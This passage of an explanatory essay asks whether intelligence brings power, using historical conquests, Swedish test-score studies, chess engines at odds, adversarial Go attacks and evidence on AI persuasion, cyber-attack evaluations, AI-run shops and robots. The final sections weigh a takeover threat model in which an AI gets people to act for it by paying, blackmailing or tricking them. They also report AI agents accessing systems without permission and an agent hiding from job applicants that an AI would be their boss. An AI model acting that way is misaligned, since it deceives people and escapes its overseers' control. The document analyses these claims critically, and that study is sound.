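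The Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital whose fall would end the war. Leaders of separate communities joined forces, and the others could keep fighting when one of them died. The Spaniards found Mapuche groups willing to help them, but no general revolt, because there was no imperial overlord to revolt against. The land also offered less treasure than Mexico or Peru, so Spain had less reason to pay for a long war.

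Nobody supposes that the Mapuche were more intelligent than the Incas, or Valdivia's men less intelligent than Pizarro's. The outcomes must therefore have differed for other reasons, such as how each society was organised, how soon it learned its enemy's methods and how many of its neighbours wanted it to fall. Factors like these can give one group power over another even when the two are equally intelligent, and a group can lose its power for the same kinds of reasons. The Mapuche lost their independence only in the 1880s, to a Chilean state with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph.

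## Whether the most intelligent people hold the most power

The conquests were between societies. Within a single society, people live under the same laws and have much the same technology, and researchers can measure differences in their intelligence directly. If intelligence brings power, the most intelligent people should tend to hold the most power.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says that the most intelligent people do not hold the most power. In January 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told TIME that "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that the most intelligent people do not want to be leaders, and that it was "quite the opposite, mostly". LeCun uses this to argue that intelligent machines need not want to take control, but whether he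 is right about people does not depend on what machines want.

The claim is about both who holds power and who wants it. In 2024, the interviewer objected that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun replied that this urge has nothing to do with intelligence.

### Swedish politicians

Sweden is a good place to test the first part because its military examined almost all young men for decades, usually at 18. A written test measured problem-solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability. The men took it before attending university or holding office, so their later success cannot have raised their scores.

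*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to records of more than 200,000 people who stood for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won seats. The scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread and equals 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so these gaps are about 10 and 13 IQ points.

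Unsuccessful candidates scored only a little above average, elected councillors scored higher, mayors higher still, and members of parliament highest. Family background explains only a small part of this, since the gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. These results contradict LeCun's "quite the opposite". They also suggest that clever men do not avoid politics, although standing for a local council is a weak sign of an urge to dominate.

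But among people near the top, more power does not always go with higher intelligence. Swedes commonly regard mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, yet the members of parliament scored higher on intelligence. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored the mayors.

Mayors did better on a second score, for leadership. Military psychologists interviewed the conscripts and rated their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Mayors scored 0.70 standard deviations above average, while academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest scores among the elite professions. The two scores overlap somewhat, because the psychologists rated leadership only for men whose cognitive scores were average or better.

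### Chief executives and height

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military records for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about 1.3 billion dollars) had higher cognitive ability than 83 per cent of men, scored higher than 92 per cent in the psychologists' interview, and was taller than 74 per cent.

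Half of these executives therefore came from the top 17 per cent in cognitive ability, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. However, the study's figures imply there were only about 145 such executives, so roughly one in 3,000 men in the top group became one. Fewer than a fifth of the executives were in the top 5 per cent.

Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. The interview score had a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. At these weights, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. On the three traits combined, the median large-company executive ranked above 95 per cent of men. But for every large-company executive, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median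 executive and did not reach the top during the seven years.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a stronger version of LeCun's claim. He writes that "the physicists are not running the world" and suggests that extreme power may be even less closely linked to abstract reasoning than to height. Among Swedish executives, however, cognitive ability counted for more than twice as much as height. But Patel has people like Stalin and Donald Trump in mind, and nobody has test scores for enough heads of state to test his suggestion.

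Ownership can matter more than any of these traits, because an heir whose family owns the company does not have to outscore other candidates to run it. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability, on average, than the chief executives of other companies. However, many of these family firms are small, and small firms have lower-scoring executives anyway.

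### The highest earners

Income is a poor measure of power, but it lets researchers study many more people than the few who run cities or large companies. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found a strong overall link between cognitive ability and wages among 59,000 Swedish men. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

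Differences in prestige between doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). The researchers think luck probably plays a major role at the top, along with the social environment a person is born into (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

The levelling off may be peculiar to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts in a preliminary paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*. The results for the two countries were remarkably similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but above that, average ability in Finland kept rising, and rose faster near the top. Terviö could not explain the difference, but suggests that the two countries may separate wages from investment income in different ways, or that some future high earners in Sweden did not try hard on the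 test. Adams and colleagues also found that pay among Swedish chief executives rose fairly steadily with their traits, though the traits explained little of the differences in pay.

The disagreement is about the shape of the curve relating intelligence to earnings. As the table shows, top earners in both countries are well above average in intelligence, but most are not among the cleverest people.

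| Group of men | Approximate share of men with lower cognitive scores |
|---|---|
| Chief executives of small Swedish companies | 69% |
| Swedish mayors | 75% |
| Swedish members of parliament | 80% |
| Top 1 per cent of Finnish earners | 80% |
| Chief executives of large Swedish companies | 83% |
| Swedish earners above €60,000 a year | 84% |

Some of the figures are averages and others are medians, and most of the Swedish ones rely on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

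### A correlation of 0.27

In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction, which occurs when a study includes only people who are already similar, such as managers who all passed the same entrance test. The correlation was stronger when intelligence was judged by other people than when it was measured by written tests, so appearing intelligent may help a leader somewhat more than being intelligent.

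A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two quantities have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. The correlation between intelligence and leadership is 0.27, and 0.27² is about 0.07, so intelligence accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership.

A correlation of this size has a modest but visible effect on individuals. Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence, higher than about 98 per cent of people, would be expected to score 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 standard deviations above average in leadership, higher than about 70 per cent of people. If both quantities follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

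Personality has effects of about the same size. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) note that earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and how effective leaders were. But those analyses had not examined personality and intelligence together, so some of the apparent effect of one may have been due to the other. The newest large meta-analysis, *Personality and leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024), draws on over 100 samples for each of its two measures of leadership, but it examines personality and does not update the estimate for intelligence.

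All these studies measure who leads a group or how well they lead it, which is different from dominance in the sense of deciding another group's fate. A popular and effective head of a school department would count as a strong leader but have little power over anyone.

### Why larger gaps may matter more

Differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap between humans and gorillas. IQ scores don't show this because they only place people relative to each other. The standard deviation would still be 15 points if everyone were almost identical. Nearly every man in the Swedish records could speak, read, follow an argument and learn a trade, and no gorilla can do all of these.

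A correlation depends on how widely people differ, so an important cause can look weak when people differ little in it. Suppose that intelligence accounts for 7 per cent of the variation in leadership and many other things account for the rest. If people differed ten times as much in intelligence, while the effect of each step in intelligence and everything else stayed the same, the variation due to intelligence would be 100 times as large and would account for nearly 90 per cent of the total.

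Nobody knows whether ten is a reasonable figure for the gap between species, because no test measures both species on one scale. The calculation also assumes that each further step in intelligence brings as much as the last. That may be wrong if ability does level off among top earners, as in Sweden. A weak link among people is therefore compatible with a strong link across species, but isn't evidence for one.

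Child monarchs come closer to showing what happens when the gap in intelligence is large. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643 at the age of four, but his mother, Anne of Austria, governed as regent with her chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin. The adults also had far more knowledge and experience than he did, so intelligence was not their only advantage. The law of succession still protected Louis, who kept the throne and took over the government when Mazarin died in 1661.

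### How less intelligent people direct more intelligent ones

Votes, ownership and law decide who holds office in countries like Sweden. Swedish voters choose mainly between parties, which rank their own candidates, and the largest party in a municipality's governing coalition picks the mayor. Left-wing parties governed 31 per cent of municipalities in 1991, 73 per cent in 1998 and 41 per cent in 2006. Power changed hands in many municipalities without any change in how intelligent people were.

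This could be a reason to set the studies aside, because institutions prevent intelligence from having the effect it would have in an open conflict. But it also supports the opposite conclusion, that intelligence does not bring power by itself and that less intelligent people can direct more intelligent ones. In Sweden, chief executives of large companies have slightly lower cognitive ability on average than engineers, yet they give engineers orders. They can do this without out-thinking their staff because the owners have given them the right to hire, promote and dismiss, and the courts will uphold that right. Patel likewise argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

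This second reading seems right about ordinary life in a stable country, though this is partly due to several conditions. Executives and engineers are close enough in ability that an executive can follow an engineer's explanation and notice if a project fails. Engineers also benefit from the laws that protect the company, and they have no shared interest in opposing people who score lower than they do. Finally, authority works only on people who accept it. Atahualpa's generals obeyed him even when he was a prisoner, but his office gave him no authority over Pizarro.

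Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does, because clever people's work benefits others. Richard Trevithick pioneered the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Patel thinks that having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire.

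The comparison between countries is harder to interpret than the one between individuals. Better schooling and health raise test scores, so prosperity can cause high scores as well as result from them. Inherited knowledge could also explain Trevithick's case, since he improved on steam engines that others had been building for about a century. But Britain went on using high-pressure steam after he had lost his money, which shows why the incomes and careers of individuals can understate what their abilities contribute to the power of a group.

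## Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

In companies and empires, it is hard to separate how well someone plans from how much force they command. Chess lets us vary the two independently. If the better player starts with a piece missing, the result shows how much material their greater skill can replace.

Masters once gave such handicaps, called odds, to amateurs who played them for money. Chess programs, or engines, now give odds to grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title.

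### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when they do worse. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect to score 0.5 per game, a player rated 200 Elo points above the opponent expects 0.76, and one rated 400 points above expects 0.91. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a player 400 points ahead should be ten times as likely to win as the opponent.

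FIDE, the international chess federation, rates the world's best players at about 2800. Grandmasters usually have at least 2500, international masters about 2400 and FIDE masters about 2300. Lichess, a free chess website, keeps its own ratings, which tend to be higher.

### Learning to play a piece down

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. Even engines this strong can play badly when they start a piece down. They choose moves as if their opponent were equally strong, and against such an opponent the position is lost whatever they play. An engine may therefore rate a move that loses slowly and simply about the same as one that a human would find hard to answer.

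Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the engine played worse as more of its pieces were removed. Without a bishop, the network sometimes evaluated positions as if the bishop were still there. The solution, described in Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), was to train the network further on games at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human play.

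| Match at knight odds | Time for each player | Score (engine–human) |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo against David Smerdon, April 2020 | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 1–5 |
| Leela against David Navara, March 2024 | 3 to 5 minutes plus 1 to 3 seconds a move | 3–7 |
| Leela with the new network against Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 (unofficial) | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |

All three humans are grandmasters. Komodo was already far above human level at ordinary chess in 2020, so general strength was not enough to overcome the handicap. Much of the later improvement seems to have come from training the network against human-like opponents, from which it learned the positions people misplay.

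### Fast games against grandmasters

Leela does best in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 at knight odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds programs on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds and was surprised that the larger handicap had not helped him more. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds, but in bullet chess, which is even faster.

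In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela had no queen and the human had no queen's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that with three minutes each, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14. Xiong said his many earlier, very fast games against Leela at full queen odds had helped.

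Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move gave a player over a minute on top of the original three minutes. Leela performed more than 100 rating points worse with the extra second, though most of these slower games came after the players had gained experience.

### A slow tournament in Jerusalem

Slow games are a harder test for an engine that starts with fewer pieces, because people have time to find simple ways of using their extra material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in November 2025 at which players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the players competed in person, which made cheating hard. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once.

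Leela played 31 games starting without a rook, against players rated from 1900 to 2463. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 155 points above their opponents would expect that score. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela played like someone rated 2321, a FIDE master. Many of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so Leela's rating at these odds may be higher.

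Leela won mostly by keeping positions complicated. Its disadvantage shrank gradually until the human made a serious mistake. The humans who won usually simplified into endgames where their extra material decided the result. They scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy in every win, which Lichess calculates by checking moves with another engine. Some players lost despite scoring over 90 per cent.

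In blitz games at rook odds, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela plays quickly at every time limit, so the difference must come mainly from how long the humans could think. The humans may also have been less motivated, since most of the blitz games were casual.

### What a missing piece costs

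A human at the break-even rating would be expected to score 50 per cent against Leela. The table gives Kaufman's estimates from 2025 and 2026, except for the figure for slow games at queen odds. That figure is extrapolated from a claim in the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* that players below FIDE master level cannot win a blitz match at queen odds. Subtracting 600 points for slow play from a FIDE master's 2300 gives 1700.

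| Leela starts without | Break-even in slow games (FIDE rating) | Break-even in blitz (Lichess rating) |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | about 2600 | about 3200 |
| A rook | about 2400 | about 3050 |
| A queen, with the human missing a knight | no estimate | about 2800 |
| Both knights | about 2000 | no estimate |
| A queen | perhaps 1700 | about 2550 |

The two columns use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The blitz estimates may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller handicap once they start winning regularly, while those who keep losing carry on. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and so waste some of their time advantage.

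To estimate how many rating points a piece is worth, we also need a rating for Leela with all its pieces, but humans lose to it too consistently to provide one. If we assume 3600, roughly the rating of the best programs on lists based on games between engines, a grandmaster rated 2600 would expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.3 per cent, which is one draw in about 160 games. The same match is even when Leela starts without a knight, so the knight is worth about 1,000 rating points. A rook is worth about 1,200 and a queen about 1,900.

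These values hold only for strong players, because weaker players are less able to keep an advantage in material. In 2008 Kaufman estimated that a knight was worth about 600 rating points between a master rated 2400 and a student rated 1800, but perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds, who often give pieces away.

The limits of skill are clearest in slow games, where the best humans have time to think and Leela cannot make up for even one missing knight. A player rated 2840, about the level of the world's best, is rated 240 points above Leela without a knight and should score about 80 per cent against it. Against Leela without a rook, the expected score rises to 93 per cent.

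With larger handicaps, even a near-beginner can win. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess faced Leela without its bishops and knights, and won after nine games and about 40 minutes. They had read some chess books as a child and knew to exchange pieces when ahead. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. With too few pieces, even a skilled player has little left to plan, and a player with only a king cannot checkmate at all.

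All these handicaps are small compared with the odds that conquerors have faced. Each side starts with 39 points by the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Leela starts with 92 per cent of its usual points without a knight, 77 per cent without its queen and 69 per cent without its bishops and knights. Pizarro's force at Cajamarca was less than half a per cent as large as Atahualpa's. But chess leaves out the main ways in which small forces have grown, because players cannot win over the enemy's pieces or bring in new ones.

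The limits could still change. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a new network for queen odds gained about 50 rating points in tests against other programs in December 2025.

### A weakness in Go programs

An engine can also lose to a much weaker opponent that starts with no extra material. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could easily beat their program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at settings far above human level.

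The attacking program won by luring KataGo into a mistake. In the main version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help during play.

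No single ranking fits these results, just as none fit the finches and juncos at the bird feeder. Amateurs beat the attacking program, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. Elo gives each player one number, so it cannot represent such a circle. A player with a higher rating does better against typical opponents but may still have a weakness that somebody could find.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the flaw by adding positions from the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the basic weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and others from the same group tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version, mostly with variations on the same attack.

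The researchers had a large advantage because their program could practise against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and losing did them no harm. In a real conflict, the weaker side may not survive its first failed attempt.

### Uncertainty outside games

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. Outside games, including in the tasks people now give AI agents, much of the relevant information is missing and other people can act in ways no rule anticipated. Better reasoning cannot fully replace missing information, especially when small errors grow over time.

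If the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days, for example, starting data that are twice as accurate extend the forecast by 1.5 days. Data 1,000 times as accurate, an improvement of about ten doublings, extend it by only about 15 days. Extending it by a year would require data about 10^73 times as accurate. A better computer model would not remove this limit, because the error comes from not knowing the present weather exactly.

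Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, apply similar reasoning to planning in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022). They argue that extra ability to process information helps less as the time horizon grows, because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to calculate the distant effects of their actions. An AI might therefore be much better than people at well-defined short tasks but only slightly better at long-term strategy. People could also use AI tools for the short tasks, further reducing the gap.

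One reply is that an agent can choose plans that need less prediction. A farmer who cannot forecast next summer's rain can still dig a reservoir. Money, allies and spare time are useful in many futures, so an agent can gather them without knowing which future will come. Cortés turned the force sent to arrest him into reinforcements, and he did not need to foresee its arrival to do so.

An agent can also correct its course as it goes. A ship's distance from its planned route might double every 1.5 days if nobody steers. If the crew measure and correct its position once a day, any error left by the measurement grows by a factor of only about 1.6 before the next correction. Instruments 1,000 times as accurate then keep the ship about 1,000 times closer to its route for the whole voyage. Without steering, they would keep it close to the route for only about 15 more days. Correction works only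 if the rudder is strong enough to bring the ship back, and weather forecasters cannot use it because they cannot steer the weather.

The reply weakens Barak and Edelman's argument but does not defeat it. Digging a reservoir takes little intelligence, so less capable rivals may also be able to use a plan that works without much prediction, and some of them will start with more land, money or allies. The argument is most convincing for plans that must be settled long in advance and cannot be changed later, and much less so when an agent can act, see what happened and act again before its opponents respond.

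## AI systems that act on the world without a body

A chess engine can win without hands because somebody else moves the pieces. Other AI programs also lack physical strength. They produce only text, images, sound and commands, so they can change their surroundings only if a person acts on this output or a machine carries out the commands. A common objection to the argument for AI risk is that software without hands will have little power, however intelligent it becomes. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much AI systems can already do through people, computer networks and robots, which researchers have begun to measure.

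### Persuading people

An AI without a body can ask people for physical help, so it matters how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

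The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best of 1,154 laypeople in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
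| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, reread their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They improved only slightly, and the change may have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

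The AI seems to owe its advantage mostly to speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, even though its conversations had more turns (an average of 6.4, against 4.7). Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of the AI's speed than of its skill in choosing arguments, though that speed did change participants' minds.

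In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this.

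The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A friend or colleague might be harder for an AI to outdo. Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from making a large sacrifice or breaking the law.

### Attacking computer networks

An AI can act on other computers without persuading anyone. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests this with a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

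In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

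Ten attempts per version are too few to measure progress precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and finished 9 of their 20 attempts between them, the newer one would finish at least 6 of its 10 about 18 per cent of the time by chance. The simulation was also easier than many real networks because the institute gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply mainly to small, poorly protected networks.

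In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that use tools to complete multi-step tasks) also accessed external computer systems without permission.

### Running a shop through human helpers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. It could not fill the fridge, but its instructions let it hire people at Andon Labs to do physical work for an hourly fee.

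The agent lost money, mostly because it was bad at business. Few of its problems came from lacking a body. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who asked for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

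The shop did better in a second phase, covered in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents almost signed a contract to supply onions at a fixed future price before an employee told them that American law forbids such contracts. People still had to deliver the goods, stack the shelves, approve purchases and get the agents out of trouble.

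In 2026 Andon Labs tried a larger shop with human employees. It gave Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 and told it to open the shop in San Francisco. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Luna did not tell them at the start of the interviews that an AI would be their only boss, and it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. However, Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own policy. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money fast by September.

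People will work for an AI manager, at least when a company backs it. Andon Labs signed the lease for the shop that the AI agent Luna manages. The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company helped with permits, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. It could take away Luna's authority at any time. The shop therefore doesn't test whether an AI could find and keep workers against its owner's wishes.

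### Guiding novices in a laboratory

An AI that relies on people to do physical work would be more powerful if it could also make up for their lack of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do this in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and had to find out for themselves how to do each task. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

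Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

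The trial found some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. A very large benefit to novices is therefore unlikely given these results, but a moderate one is still possible.

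Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also made mistakes that beginners may have been unable to recognise. Two in five people with access to AI never showed it a picture of their work.

The AI in this trial only gave advice when asked, whereas an AI directing people to do physical work would presumably watch them and decide what they should do next. Newer models might also help more, and a trained technician could catch errors that a beginner would miss.

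### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

With capable enough robots, an AI could do physical work without human helpers. Many robot researchers now use *RoboCasa365*, a simulation of 365 household tasks in 2,500 kitchens. Its standard test has 50 tasks, which range from opening a drawer to jobs with many steps. The table compares four systems from 2026, the first three on the standard test and the fourth on a separate set of 24 kitchen tasks.

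| System | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Riemann-1.0* (2026) | Extra training on the 50 test tasks | 62.6% |
| *CheckVLA* (2026) | No training in the test kitchens | 36.1% |
| *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) | The organisation that maintains the test ran it | 23.6% |
| *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) | A general AI model with no training in these kitchens | 22.1% |

Success varied greatly between tasks. The robot in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* moved an object from the sink to the counter in 97 per cent of attempts, but turned off the stove in only 13 per cent and never arranged the tea things. *RoboCasa365* (2026), the paper that introduced the simulation, describes other typical failures, such as one robot dropping a bowl just before putting it in the microwave and another trying to light the wrong burner. An adult would rarely fail at such tasks, even in an unfamiliar kitchen.

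Unfamiliar conditions make robots less reliable. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, the developers' own system succeeded in 53.9 per cent of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3 per cent under unfamiliar ones. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general robot models on tasks for which they had no specific training. None succeeded in more than 30 per cent of attempts on any task, and none retrieved an object from inside a container.

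Physical robots also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), one basic system's success rate fell from 18 per cent in familiar set-ups to 8 per cent in altered ones. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) found that two systems did worse on physical mobile robots when the objects and starting positions were new.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because some tests give the robot more help. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated robot in the *RoboCasa365* kitchens, but it can read the code that decides whether the robot has succeeded, and a real kitchen has no such code.

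### Whether an AI needs its own hands

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection about hands in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI can get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. False information from an AI also led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

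The persuasion experiments and the shops support part of this reply, since they show that an AI can change people's minds and that people will follow its instructions for pay. But the crime boss had associates, money and a reputation before he went to prison, and an AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to acquire them first. The users who wanted ChatGPT-4o back were asking a company to restore a product they liked, which doesn't show that people would take serious risks for an AI.

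Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The laboratory trial does not support this, but it is only weak evidence against it, because it tested much weaker models and untrained people.

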